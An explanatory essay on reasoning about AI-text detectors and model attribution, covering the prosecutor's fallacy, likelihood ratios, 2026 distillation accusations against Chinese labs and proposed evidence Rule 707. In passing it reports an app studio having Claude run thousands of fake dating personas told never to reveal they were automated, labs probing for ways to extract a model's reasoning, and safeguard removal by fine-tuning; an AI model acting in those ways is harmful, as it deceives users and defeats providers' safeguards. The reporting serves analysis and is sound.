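In 1998, the British forensic scientists Cook, Evett and colleagues set out a hierarchy of propositions, which sorts the claims in a criminal case into three levels. Suppose the police find glass fragments on the coat of a man suspected of burglary. The source-level claim is that the fragments came from the window broken in the burglary, the activity-level claim is that he broke the window, and the offence-level claim is that he committed the burglary.

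Moving up a level requires new information. To judge whether the man broke the window, a scientist needs to know how much glass usually lands on someone who breaks a window, and how much could land on a passer-by. To judge whether he committed burglary, the court needs to know what he did next and why.

Schnell describes a similar chain for AI-written text. It starts with statistical resemblance, one step below the source level, and ends with a breach of the rules.

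| Schnell's step | Forensic level | Glass on a coat | Harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | None (this is the finding itself) | The fragments look like the window's glass | The code has features typical of model M |
| Class of source | Source | The fragments came from the window | M wrote the code |
| A person's actions | Activity | The suspect broke the window | The suspect had M write the code |
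| Breach of rules | Offence | The suspect committed the burglary | The suspect committed a crime by doing so |

According to Schnell, a detector may contribute evidence to the first one or two steps, and each further step needs more evidence or more assumptions. The product rule shows how doubt accumulates along the way:

$$P(\text{crime})=P(\text{M wrote it})\times P(\text{suspect had M write it}\mid\text{M wrote it})\times P(\text{crime}\mid\text{suspect had M write it})$$

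Each probability takes all the evidence into account. If the three factors are 95%, 50% and 80%, their product is 38%. The product leaves out other ways the suspect could be guilty, such as having written the code by hand.

### Harmful code from an open-weight model

Suppose harmful code turns up on a company's server and a test links it to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Before the test, investigators thought there was a 10% chance that this model had written the code. The match raises this source probability to 95%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 171. About 10,000 people run the model, including 50 employees of its developer, and nothing else distinguishes one from another.

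| Claim | Before the match | After the match |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the code | 10% | 95% |
| One of the developer's employees had the model write it | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| One particular user had the model write it | 0.001% | 0.0095% |

The match is strong evidence about the model, but the chance that any particular user was responsible is still only about 1 in 10,500. Reading the 95% as the probability that the developer was behind the code would overstate that probability by a factor of 200. The code would have the same features whichever of the 10,000 users typed the request, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and the match is no reason to suspect one more than another.

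A match can help when other evidence has narrowed the suspects to people who use different tools. Suppose the police have two equally likely suspects. One has this model write half of his programs, and the other writes everything by hand. If the test flags 95% of the model's programs and 0.1% of human ones, a match makes it 99.8% likely that the first suspect made the code. But if there is a 5% chance that the second suspect would have downloaded the model and used it for this attack, the probability falls to 91%.

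The match is more directly relevant to a different accusation, that the developer released a model capable of writing such code, because that claim does not depend on who the user was. But the user may have trained the model further to remove its safeguards, and a modified copy may keep the original's style.

### A closed model whose provider keeps logs

Now suppose the code matches a closed model, which people can use only through its provider, and the source probability is again 95%. The provider can search its logs for an account that received the code. Assume the search has a 90% chance of finding such an account if the model wrote the code, and a 1% chance of giving a misleading result if something else wrote it.

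If the search succeeds, the source probability rises to 99.9%, and the investigators have an account to examine. If it finds nothing, the probability falls from 95% to 66%. But the provider has agreed with some customers to keep no record of their exchanges. If half of the model's use leaves no logs, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability only to 91%.

The date of a logged exchange also matters, as does whether the user or the model supplied the code. After an attack, security analysts may paste the malware into a chatbot and ask for an explanation or a corrected version, so their accounts would contain the code too. The investigators therefore need to find an account that received the code from the model before anyone else could have copied it.

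An account can also belong to someone other than the person who used it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a criminal who stole a company's API key, the credential that lets a program use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, an account used to help write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Even if it were certain that such an account had received some harmful code, each customer would have less than an 8% chance of being responsible, assuming all were equally likely to have requested it.

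### When the product and the model have different makers

Resellers also make it harder to trace groups of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one proxy network reselling model access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

A company can also build a product on another company's model. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personalities on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, these personalities held conversations with at least 25,000 people. A test that attributed the messages to Claude would have identified the model correctly, but not the studio that designed the deception and instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated.

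The same apps employed real people, who chose from three replies suggested by a different AI model. A detector could correctly label such a message AI-written even though a person had chosen to send it. Similarly, a programmer might write the harmful part of a program by hand and have a model add the comments and the installation script. Comments were the strongest clue for Bisztray and colleagues' classifier, so a match could depend mainly on the harmless part.

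GPT-5.6 Pro generated portions of the early drafts of Schnell's own essay. Schnell then rewrote most sections and took responsibility for the result. A test that correctly identified some of the model's sentences would not show who chose the argument or checked the mathematics.

A product's label can also name the wrong model. Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. It accused DeepSeek of doing the same with requests from selected users of coding tools.

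If this is true, some answers that users received from "Kimi" came from Claude, and a classifier that labelled them "Claude" would have been right. A researcher who collected samples through Moonshot's service could then mistake Claude's writing for evidence that Kimi resembles Claude. Running a downloaded copy of Kimi's weights avoids this problem. Comparing that copy's answers with the service's could also help outsiders check for forwarding, although any difference might only mean that the company is running another version of its own model.

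### Models that call themselves by another name

People sometimes ask a chatbot which model it is and treat the answer as a confession. But a language model produces a name in the same way as its other words, from patterns in its training data and from the instructions it receives. It cannot look up who trained it. If a product sold under another name calls itself Claude, there are several possible reasons:

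- The product may be forwarding requests to Claude.
- Its developer may have trained it on Claude's answers.
- It may have learned the phrase from web pages that quote Claude.
- The operator, or an earlier message in the conversation, may have told it to use that name.

Only the first of these makes the name correct. The second would support an accusation of distillation, but the answer alone is not enough to tell it apart from the third and fourth.

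Suppose Claude gives its own name 99% of the time and a rival model wrongly calls itself Claude 5% of the time. A single answer of "Claude" would then have a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of Claude. But if 100 people each ask the rival once, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will be told "Claude", and that is the conversation people are likely to share. Asking the question 100 times and counting all the answers is more informative. At these rates, a model that calls itself Claude five times out of 100 is almost certainly not Claude.

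To use a model's claims to be Claude as evidence of distillation, an accuser would need to know how often similar models that weren't distilled from Claude make the same claim. The models need to be similar because one trained on recent web pages has seen far more chatbot conversations than one trained on older text.

### Accusations based on account records

In 2026, American companies accused Chinese developers of distillation based on their own account records. OpenAI wrote to a committee of the House of Representatives on February 12 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers, which pass requests on, to hide where their requests came from. It also said that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The News. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

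Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Its September report covered seven companies and gave much larger numbers:

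| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
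| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

These figures do not count training examples. Moonshot's total may include requests it forwarded for customers, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to the report, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so its own accounts would not show how much it had obtained.

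### What the account evidence adds

Account records can be much stronger evidence than similar style, because they can show someone collecting the outputs. They still have to distinguish the accused company from others who might have operated the accounts, including rival labs and resellers.

In its February post, Anthropic said that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. These signs are good evidence that one operator controlled the accounts. But a reseller also controls many accounts, so the likelihood ratio for DeepSeek over a reseller may be close to 1. The signs also tend to occur together whoever the operator is, so multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would repeat the mistake made with beards and moustaches in *Collins*.

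Shared infrastructure is similarly weak evidence of who sent a request. Anthropic found that some accounts in a group used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If the three companies had sent equal amounts of traffic through those accounts, a request from one of the accounts would have a one-in-three chance of being Alibaba's.

Details that identify individual employees are more useful for telling companies apart. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. A matching work email address would be much stronger evidence than a common surname or a job title. If one innocent account in 10,000 matched someone senior at an AI company by chance, a search of 24,000 accounts would produce about two such matches. Several matches to the same company within one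 coordinated group would be much harder to explain as chance.

Anthropic also cited the timing of the traffic it attributed to MiniMax. The traffic matched MiniMax's public product roadmap, and nearly half of it moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. The switch adds little evidence that MiniMax was responsible, because a reseller's customers might also want the newest model. The roadmap match is stronger evidence if the analysts predicted a release date from the traffic than if they looked for a matching date afterwards.

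The wording of the requests is the best evidence of their purpose. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then converted the results into training data. Another lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. Ordinary customers have little reason to do this, so the likelihood ratio for data collection over normal use should be high. The requests are weak evidence of which lab sent them, since several labs wanted the same thing.

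### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. But its post summarises the evidence without including the underlying records, so outsiders cannot see which details matched or how many other explanations the analysts tested. Anthropic has reasons to withhold the records, since they could expose customers' data and help others avoid detection.

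The analysts' likelihood ratio compares how probable the records are if the accusation is true with how probable they are if it is false. A reader has only the accusation, and therefore has to compare how probable it is that the company would make it in each case. Suppose a company would publish 90% of its correct attributions and 10% of its mistaken ones. The accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 9 for the reader, even if the records would support a ratio of a million. A reader may also reasonably consider that Anthropic competes with the accused companies and used the February post to argue for controls on chip exports.

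A second accuser with its own records can add a lot of evidence. Just Security treated OpenAI's letter as corroboration of Anthropic's account, and the two companies did describe similar behaviour by DeepSeek. But Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and relied in some cases on what industry partners had seen. If both companies used the same list of suspicious addresses, they could have made the same mistake.

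The American security agencies' advisory of September 8 may add independent evidence. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory names six companies and lists the models each one targeted and how it disguised its requests. The agencies could have had intelligence that the developers of the targeted models lacked. But if the agencies relied mainly on those developers' reports, their agreement adds much less than a separate investigation would.

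### From collecting outputs to training a model

A provider's logs record what left its servers, but the training happens on the other company's computers, so proving it usually takes further evidence. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's outputs to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it linked the exchanges to those versions. Anthropic may have good evidence, because several labs also used Claude to build their training systems. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs, so Claude's logs could contain direct evidence of how SenseTime used the data.

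Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that a lab's employees ran the accounts and, if they did, 90% likely that the lab trained a released model on the answers. Suppose also that such training had a 50% chance of making a large difference to the model. The probability is then 95% that employees ran the accounts, 86% that the lab also trained the model on the answers, and 43% that this training also made a large difference. Someone who accepts the first figure can still doubt that the model owes much of its ability to copying. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* pointed out in October that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry.

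Politicians have sometimes skipped these steps. When OpenAI's letter became public, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times (2026). The letter's evidence about accounts and software supports a claim that employees collected outputs, but it doesn't establish how much those outputs contributed to DeepSeek's models.

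Timing can also be evidence against a particular accusation. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) quotes a reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

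This is a good argument against the claim that K3 depended heavily on Fable. It does not rule out a short, late round of training on Fable's answers. Labs can collect data quickly, and such a round may not need much. Alibaba's operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Microsoft used only about 850,000 pairs of answers in a late stage of phi-4's training. The argument also does not apply to Claude models released before Fable.

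Anthropic's September report gives Kratsios's specific accusation little support. It describes the campaigns as targeting Claude Opus models and says most of the requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day sample went to Opus. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. Moonshot could therefore have distilled Claude even if Kratsios named the wrong Claude model.

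Some replies to these accusations concern the offence level instead. Shen cites experts who argued that copyright does not protect a model's outputs, so using them is not theft of intellectual property. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, a former research director at SenseTime, defended distillation as a widely used technique. Both arguments could be right even if the companies collected everything Anthropic says they did.

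China's Ministry of Commerce made both kinds of objection on September 9, calling the American agencies' claims groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li. Anthropic published its longer report a day later, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) notes, so the ministry was not responding to that report's account evidence.

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method. It objects when companies do this covertly and without permission, often through fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Proof that a lab trained on Claude's answers would therefore not establish that the lab did so covertly and without permission.

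## How often the error is made and what wording reduces it

Prosecutors, a DNA expert and the inventors of a watermark have all confused the two probabilities in real cases, so training doesn't always prevent the error. But these cases can't show how common it is, because nobody counted the people who got it right. Psychologists have tried to measure this by giving many people the same evidence and comparing their answers.

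### Two experiments with students

In 1987, Thompson and Schumann gave 144 undergraduates a written case about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. Police caught a suspect nearby who fit the clerk's description of the robber's build and clothes, and they found the mask and the money in a trash can. On average, the students put the probability that the suspect was the robber at 25%. They then read that the suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask, and that 2% of people would match. Half the students read each of two wordings of the 2% figure.

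| Wording | Answered exactly 98% | Left their estimate unchanged | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2% chance that his hair would match if he were innocent | 16 of 72 (22%) | 6 of 72 (8%) | 72% |
| 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million | 3 of 72 (4%) | 12 of 72 (17%) | 53% |

People who commit the prosecutor's fallacy answer 98%, and those who commit the defence attorney's fallacy leave their estimate unchanged. The wording with a head count greatly reduced the number of 98% answers. It also doubled the number of unchanged estimates, but that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

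This way of counting is rough. A student who started at 50% would have been right to answer 98%, and a student who transposed the 2% but then allowed for other doubts would have given a lower figure and not been counted. But when students who answered 98% explained their reasoning, they commonly gave one of two fallacious reasons. Some thought 98% followed directly from the 2%, and others thought there was only a 2% chance that someone else had committed the robbery.

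Most students erred in the other direction. Applying Bayes' rule to each student's starting estimate gives an average of 93%, but their final estimates averaged 63%.

The second experiment used the murder case with the bandaged neighbour, in which a detective's 10% suspicion should rise to 92% after a blood match. Each of the 73 students read both the prosecution's fallacious argument and the defence's. Fifty students called the defence's argument correct, 21 called the prosecution's correct, and only 16 rejected both. The students' average answer for how strongly the detective should now suspect the neighbour was 28%. Only three ever answered 99%, so most of those who approved of the prosecutor's reasoning did not adopt its conclusion.

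### Agreeing with the fallacy and acting on it

*Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) reports the same gap in a larger experiment with 541 jury-eligible Americans recruited online. Participants read about a sexual assault in which an expert linked a suspect to the scene through either DNA or a shoeprint. The expert gave the strength of the match as a match probability, as a likelihood ratio or in words such as "moderate support". The number was 100 in some versions and a million in others.

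Participants then judged whether certain sentences were correct interpretations of the testimony. Two of the sentences transposed the probability:

| Expert's wording | Accepted "only one chance in 100 that it came from anyone else" | Accepted "100 times more likely to have come from Kelly than from a random person" |
|---|---|---|
| Match probability | 75% | 57% |
| Likelihood ratio | 62% | 91% |
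| Words only | 16% | 18% |

(The sentences are shortened here, and participants in the stronger versions read "a million" instead of "100".)

People tended to accept whichever sentence sounded most like what the expert had said. The 91% may overstate the confusion, because the second sentence has a correct reading. If Kelly and one particular untested person were equally likely to be the source beforehand, the match makes Kelly 100 times as likely as that person to be the source. The first sentence has no correct reading, yet most people who heard either kind of number accepted it.

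The low figures for words are less encouraging than they look. The expert in that group gave no numbers, so participants could reject both sentences just because the expert had not mentioned "one in 100". Conviction rates in that group were also no higher for "very strong" support than for "moderate" support.

Thompson and Newman also report the share of people who accepted at least one of the two sentences, which was 78% for match probabilities, 86% for likelihood ratios and 26% for words. The 86% cannot be based on the same people as the 91% in the table, because the share who accepted at least one sentence cannot be smaller than the share who accepted a particular one. Both figures show that a large majority of those who heard a likelihood ratio misinterpreted it.

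Participants rated their understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. Yet only 24% voted to convict after hearing about DNA and 10% after hearing about a shoeprint, which means that many must have accepted a transposed statement and still acquitted. Those who estimated guilt on a scale of rounded chances treated a one-in-a-million match, on average, as if its likelihood ratio were about 100. Some of that caution was justified, because the expert had admitted that a laboratory error or planted evidence could incriminate an innocent man. Participants gave the DNA match about as much weight as their own estimates of those risks called for, but they gave the shoeprint too little.

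These results suggest that people often commit the fallacy when interpreting a number, but less often when reaching a verdict. In an earlier study by Thompson and two colleagues, which Thompson and Newman summarise, people from a county jury pool assessed DNA evidence with a match probability of one in a trillion. They too gave the DNA roughly the weight that Bayes' rule requires, but gave it too much when the chance of a laboratory error was high.

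Professionals also make the error. De Keijser and Elffers looked for fallacious readings among judges, lawyers and forensic scientists in a 2012 study, using the method of testing sentences that Thompson and Newman later adopted.

### Do natural frequencies help?

A common recommendation is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, such as "1 in 1,000 people would match", because many people find counts easier to reason about. The students' results seem to support this. But the expert in Thompson and Newman's study also gave a frequency, "approximately one in one hundred people" with a consistent DNA profile, and then restated it as a chance. Three quarters of those who heard a match probability still accepted the sentence about one chance in 100.

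One difference is that the students also learned that about 20,000 people in the city would match. A head count makes it easier to imagine someone else as the source. It can also lead people to give the match too little weight, since it mentions only the false matches. The average estimate with that wording was 53%, much further below the Bayesian answer than the 72% with the other wording.

A fairer wording for a detector's results would give the numbers of both correct and false flags. If the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and 1% of essays are written by AI, the wording could be "among 10,000 essays like these, the detector will flag about 95 written by AI and 99 written by students". Readers can see from this that a flag is right about half the time. This proposal is reasonable but unproven, because neither experiment tested a wording with both counts.

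### How people read AI scores

A detector that displays "98% AI-generated" makes the mistake even easier, because the phrase sounds like the probability that AI wrote the text. Schnell expects most readers to take it that way but offers no survey. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), a paper on detectors that explain their verdicts, gives a hypothetical example of a professor who sees "95% AI" and promptly accuses the student. Thompson and Newman's participants favoured interpretations that echoed the expert's words, which makes Schnell's expectation plausible. But the participants' verdicts suggest that a teacher might believe the 98% figure and still hesitate to punish the student.

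Sun, Ko, Bitton and their colleagues measured how often model classifiers name the wrong model, but not how often readers mistake "97% ChatGPT" for a 97% probability that ChatGPT wrote the text. Researchers could measure that misreading by adapting the 1987 experiment. Teachers or editors would receive a base rate and a detector's error rates, read the detector's result in one of several wordings, and estimate the probability that AI wrote the text.

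Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tested how well people spot AI material without a tool. They asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance. They were too quick to dismiss genuine text as fabricated, and legal training did not help. A teacher's own impression that a text sounds like AI may therefore add little independent support to a detector's flag.

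### Accusations at universities

ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes two students accused of cheating. In April 2025, a senior at the University at Buffalo was accused of cheating on three assignments because of Turnitin's results. She convinced the university that she had not cheated, then started a petition against its use of the software. The other student was accused of using AI for a law school appellate brief. She had spent eight weeks on it and had extensive records, including her instructor's feedback, and the school dismissed the case.

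Neither account explains what the accuser thought the number meant. An instructor might have read a score as the probability of AI use, or might have trusted any flag. The cases are evidence of heavy reliance on detectors, which is a broader problem than transposition. They also cannot be used to estimate a rate. Keith Altman, a lawyer who represents accused students, told the ABA Journal that he had seen professors' accusations "collapse under scrutiny", but students who did cheat have less reason to hire him or talk to reporters.

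In another example from the article, the lawyer Antony Haynes gave ChatGPT seven excerpts from his own pre-pandemic writing and asked which ones AI had written. ChatGPT answered with explicit probabilities of AI authorship, which were at least 30% for every excerpt and 60% to 80% for one. If these probabilities had been sound and independent, the chance that Haynes wrote all seven would have been less than 5%, but anyone who knew when he wrote them would have put it close to 100%.

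### Not the sole basis

Turnitin warns that its detector should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". The University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal that instructors need additional evidence to meet its standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not).

This rule is sensible, but it does not specify how much weight a panel should give the score. Suppose AI wrote 1% of the essays, and the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. A flag then raises the probability of AI authorship to 16%, and a teacher's impression with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to 28%. A panel that misreads the flag as a 95% probability would reach 97% after adding the same impression. Both panels followed the rule by considering additional evidence, but only the second would find the student guilty. Starting from the correct 16%, the additional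 evidence would need a likelihood ratio of more than 5 to raise the probability to even 50%.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) recommends that institutions treat detector output as weak evidence. In its experiment with Pangram and GPTZero, permitted AI editing triggered flags, while a tool for disguising AI text reduced the detection rate for AI-labelled text to below 4%. A flag is weak evidence when the likely alternative is permitted editing, but "weak" understates its value when the alternative is that the student used no AI and the detector's false-positive rate for such students is 0.1%.

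*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) opposes outright bans on detectors. It recommends that institutions agree on a policy instead of leaving the decision to each instructor, and that instructors compare take-home essays with supervised writing.

### Reporting a likelihood ratio

Many forensic scientists would instead have the expert name two hypotheses, give the likelihood ratio between them, and leave the prior to the people who will hear the rest of the evidence. A British association of forensic laboratories also recommends a verbal scale, which Thompson and Newman reproduce. The last column applies this scale to examples from DNA and AI cases.

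| Likelihood ratio | Support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Weak or limited | Copyleaks' "OpenAI" label, for OpenAI over DeepSeek-R1 (1.3) |
| 10–100 | Moderate | OpenAI's watermark on a 200-token passage (80) |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate (950) |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Troy Brown's DNA, for Brown over one of his brothers (6,500 by Romero's estimate) |
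| 10,000–1 million | Very strong | Pangram's claim of one error in 24,000, with 95% sensitivity (about 23,000) |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong | Brown's DNA, for Brown over an unrelated man (3 million) |

The expert has to name the alternative hypothesis because the likelihood ratio can change greatly with it. Based on Copyleaks' own error counts, its "OpenAI" label has a likelihood ratio of about 1,900 for OpenAI over the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The label gives strong support for OpenAI over Gemini but weak support for OpenAI over DeepSeek-R1.

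The ratio should also allow for mistakes such as laboratory errors, which Thompson and Newman's expert left out of his figures.

Some writers want the report to include the posterior as well. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a proposal for academic publishing, argues that nobody can interpret a score without assuming how common violations are. It recommends stating the prior, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability that the author broke the policy. One of its example reports gives a 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting, with a warning that the calibration is weak for reviews under 300 words. Another gives a p-value of 0.049 and identifies the reference population by naming the set of reviews used for calibration, but many readers would still be tempted to infer a 95% chance of guilt.

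*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) gives results for more than one prior probability of copying. It tests exercises designed so that students who blindly copy from particular AI assistants give recognisable answers. For one assignment, the test catches at least 95% of modelled copying, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.072%. The probability of copying after a flag is therefore at least 93.0% if the prior is 1%, and at least 98.6% if it is 5%.

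These figures depend on a teacher's estimates of how honest students would answer. With more cautious assumptions, the false-positive rate could be about 2%, and the two guaranteed minimums fall to 31.7% and 70.8%. The test worked poorly on GPT-5.4, for which catching 95% of copying would mean flagging about 26% of honest students. With a prior of 5%, a flagged student would have only a 16% chance of having copied from that model.

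### Objections to likelihood ratios

The most damaging objection to likelihood ratios is that people misread them too. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, people given likelihood ratios were at least as likely to accept a transposed sentence as people given match probabilities. Stronger evidence raised conviction rates when it was presented as a match probability, but not when it was presented as a likelihood ratio or its verbal equivalent. Thompson and Newman conclude that the best format may depend on the kind of evidence.

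A likelihood ratio therefore summarizes the evidence better than it prevents the fallacy. It includes the sensitivity, which a match probability omits, and it requires the expert to name an alternative hypothesis. Lay readers probably also need an explicit warning and a few worked examples of posterior probabilities alongside the ratio, although these experiments did not test that combination.

Someone must also choose a prior, and a judge or teacher may have no good way to do so. Omitting the prior from the report doesn't remove it from the decision, because committing the prosecutor's fallacy amounts to assuming even odds. Showing results for several priors at least lets the panel see whether its disagreement about the prior would change the conclusion.

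In 1970, Finkelstein and Fairley proposed that experts show jurors how a match would change a range of prior probabilities. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe opposed such calculations at trial in his 1971 reply, *Trial by Mathematics*. He feared that a precise number would overshadow evidence that is harder to quantify, including the possibility that someone had framed the defendant. Asking jurors to put a number on guilt before they had heard the whole case also seemed to him to conflict with the presumption of innocence.

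The experiments give only limited support to the fear that numbers will overshadow other evidence. Students in both 1987 experiments gave the numbers too little weight on average, and Thompson and Newman's participants did the same with shoeprint evidence. But the average can be low even when a minority put the probability of guilt at 98%, and one such member may be enough to sway a small disciplinary panel. None of these experiments tested Finkelstein and Fairley's chart.

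The presumption of innocence is less of an obstacle to using a prior if the prior concerns who wrote a text rather than whether someone is guilty. A panel can start from the base rate for the class and so treat the accused student like any other. Tribe's objection is stronger in a criminal trial, where the jury must decide guilt.

### Two claims rewritten

Suppose GPTZero gives an admissions essay a high-confidence "AI" label and an officer reports only "AI-generated, high confidence". For an essay submitted to the program that Isley and colleagues studied, a sounder report would be:

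> GPTZero labelled this essay "AI" with high confidence. It gave that label to no more than 3 in 1,000 essays submitted to this program before ChatGPT's release. In tests on other kinds of writing, it caught about 97% of fully AI-written texts. The label is therefore roughly 320 times as likely if AI wrote the whole essay as if the applicant used no AI. That ratio is not the probability that AI wrote the essay. If that probability was 1% before the test, it is now about 76%; if it was 10%, it is now about 97%. These figures do not apply if the applicant wrote the essay and had AI polish it.

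The 97% sensitivity comes from Jabarian and Imas because Isley and colleagues did not know which applicants had used AI, so they could not measure how many AI essays GPTZero missed. Jabarian and Imas used a different threshold, so the high-confidence label's true sensitivity may be lower. At 80%, the ratio would fall only to about 270. The false-positive rate affects the result much more, and the program's own old essays are a very good reference population for estimating it.

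The attribution claim to rewrite is the one about DeepSeek, which some news sites turned into proof of copying. The same finding in sound form would be:

Three classifiers trained on four model families all labelled 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts "OpenAI". They gave the same label to 26% and 0% of the texts from two other models with no known training on OpenAI's outputs. Two models are too few for a reliable likelihood ratio. DeepSeek-R1's resemblance to OpenAI's models could also come from public datasets or web pages that contain OpenAI's outputs.

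This version gives no probability of copying, but it still reports an unusual resemblance that would justify further investigation.

### Proposed Rule 707

American courts already have some control over how experts present such evidence. Under the *Daubert* standard, federal judges consider whether an expert's method is testable and has a known error rate, among other factors. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Mikros (2025) argues that current AI-text detectors raise concerns under this standard because they produce false positives and are easy to evade.

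According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. The same gap could let other lay witnesses read out a detector's score.

The federal committee responsible for the rules of evidence drafted Rule 707, which would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

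Many commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Other commenters feared the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

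On May 7, 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance the rule. Its report (2026) includes a revised draft that refers to "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. The committee would have to publish this draft for comment again, and it chose to consult technology experts first.

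The revised draft would help with some of the errors behind a misleading match. Under its explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Those questions would expose a detector trained on English and used on Kazakh, or a classifier whose list of possible sources omits the likely one. But the note does not cover base rates or how a witness should word the result. A detector with an actual false-positive rate of 1% could satisfy the rule, and a lawyer could still tell the jury that there was a 1% chance the defendant wrote the text himself.

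The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party that calls an exhibit an AI fabrication would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. This standard concerns the posterior probability that the exhibit is authentic, so a judge who mistook a detector's false-positive rate for that probability could exclude a genuine document.

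Rule 707 is not in force, and its future is uncertain. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin instead proposes extending the hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person said, to cover what an AI system "told" them.
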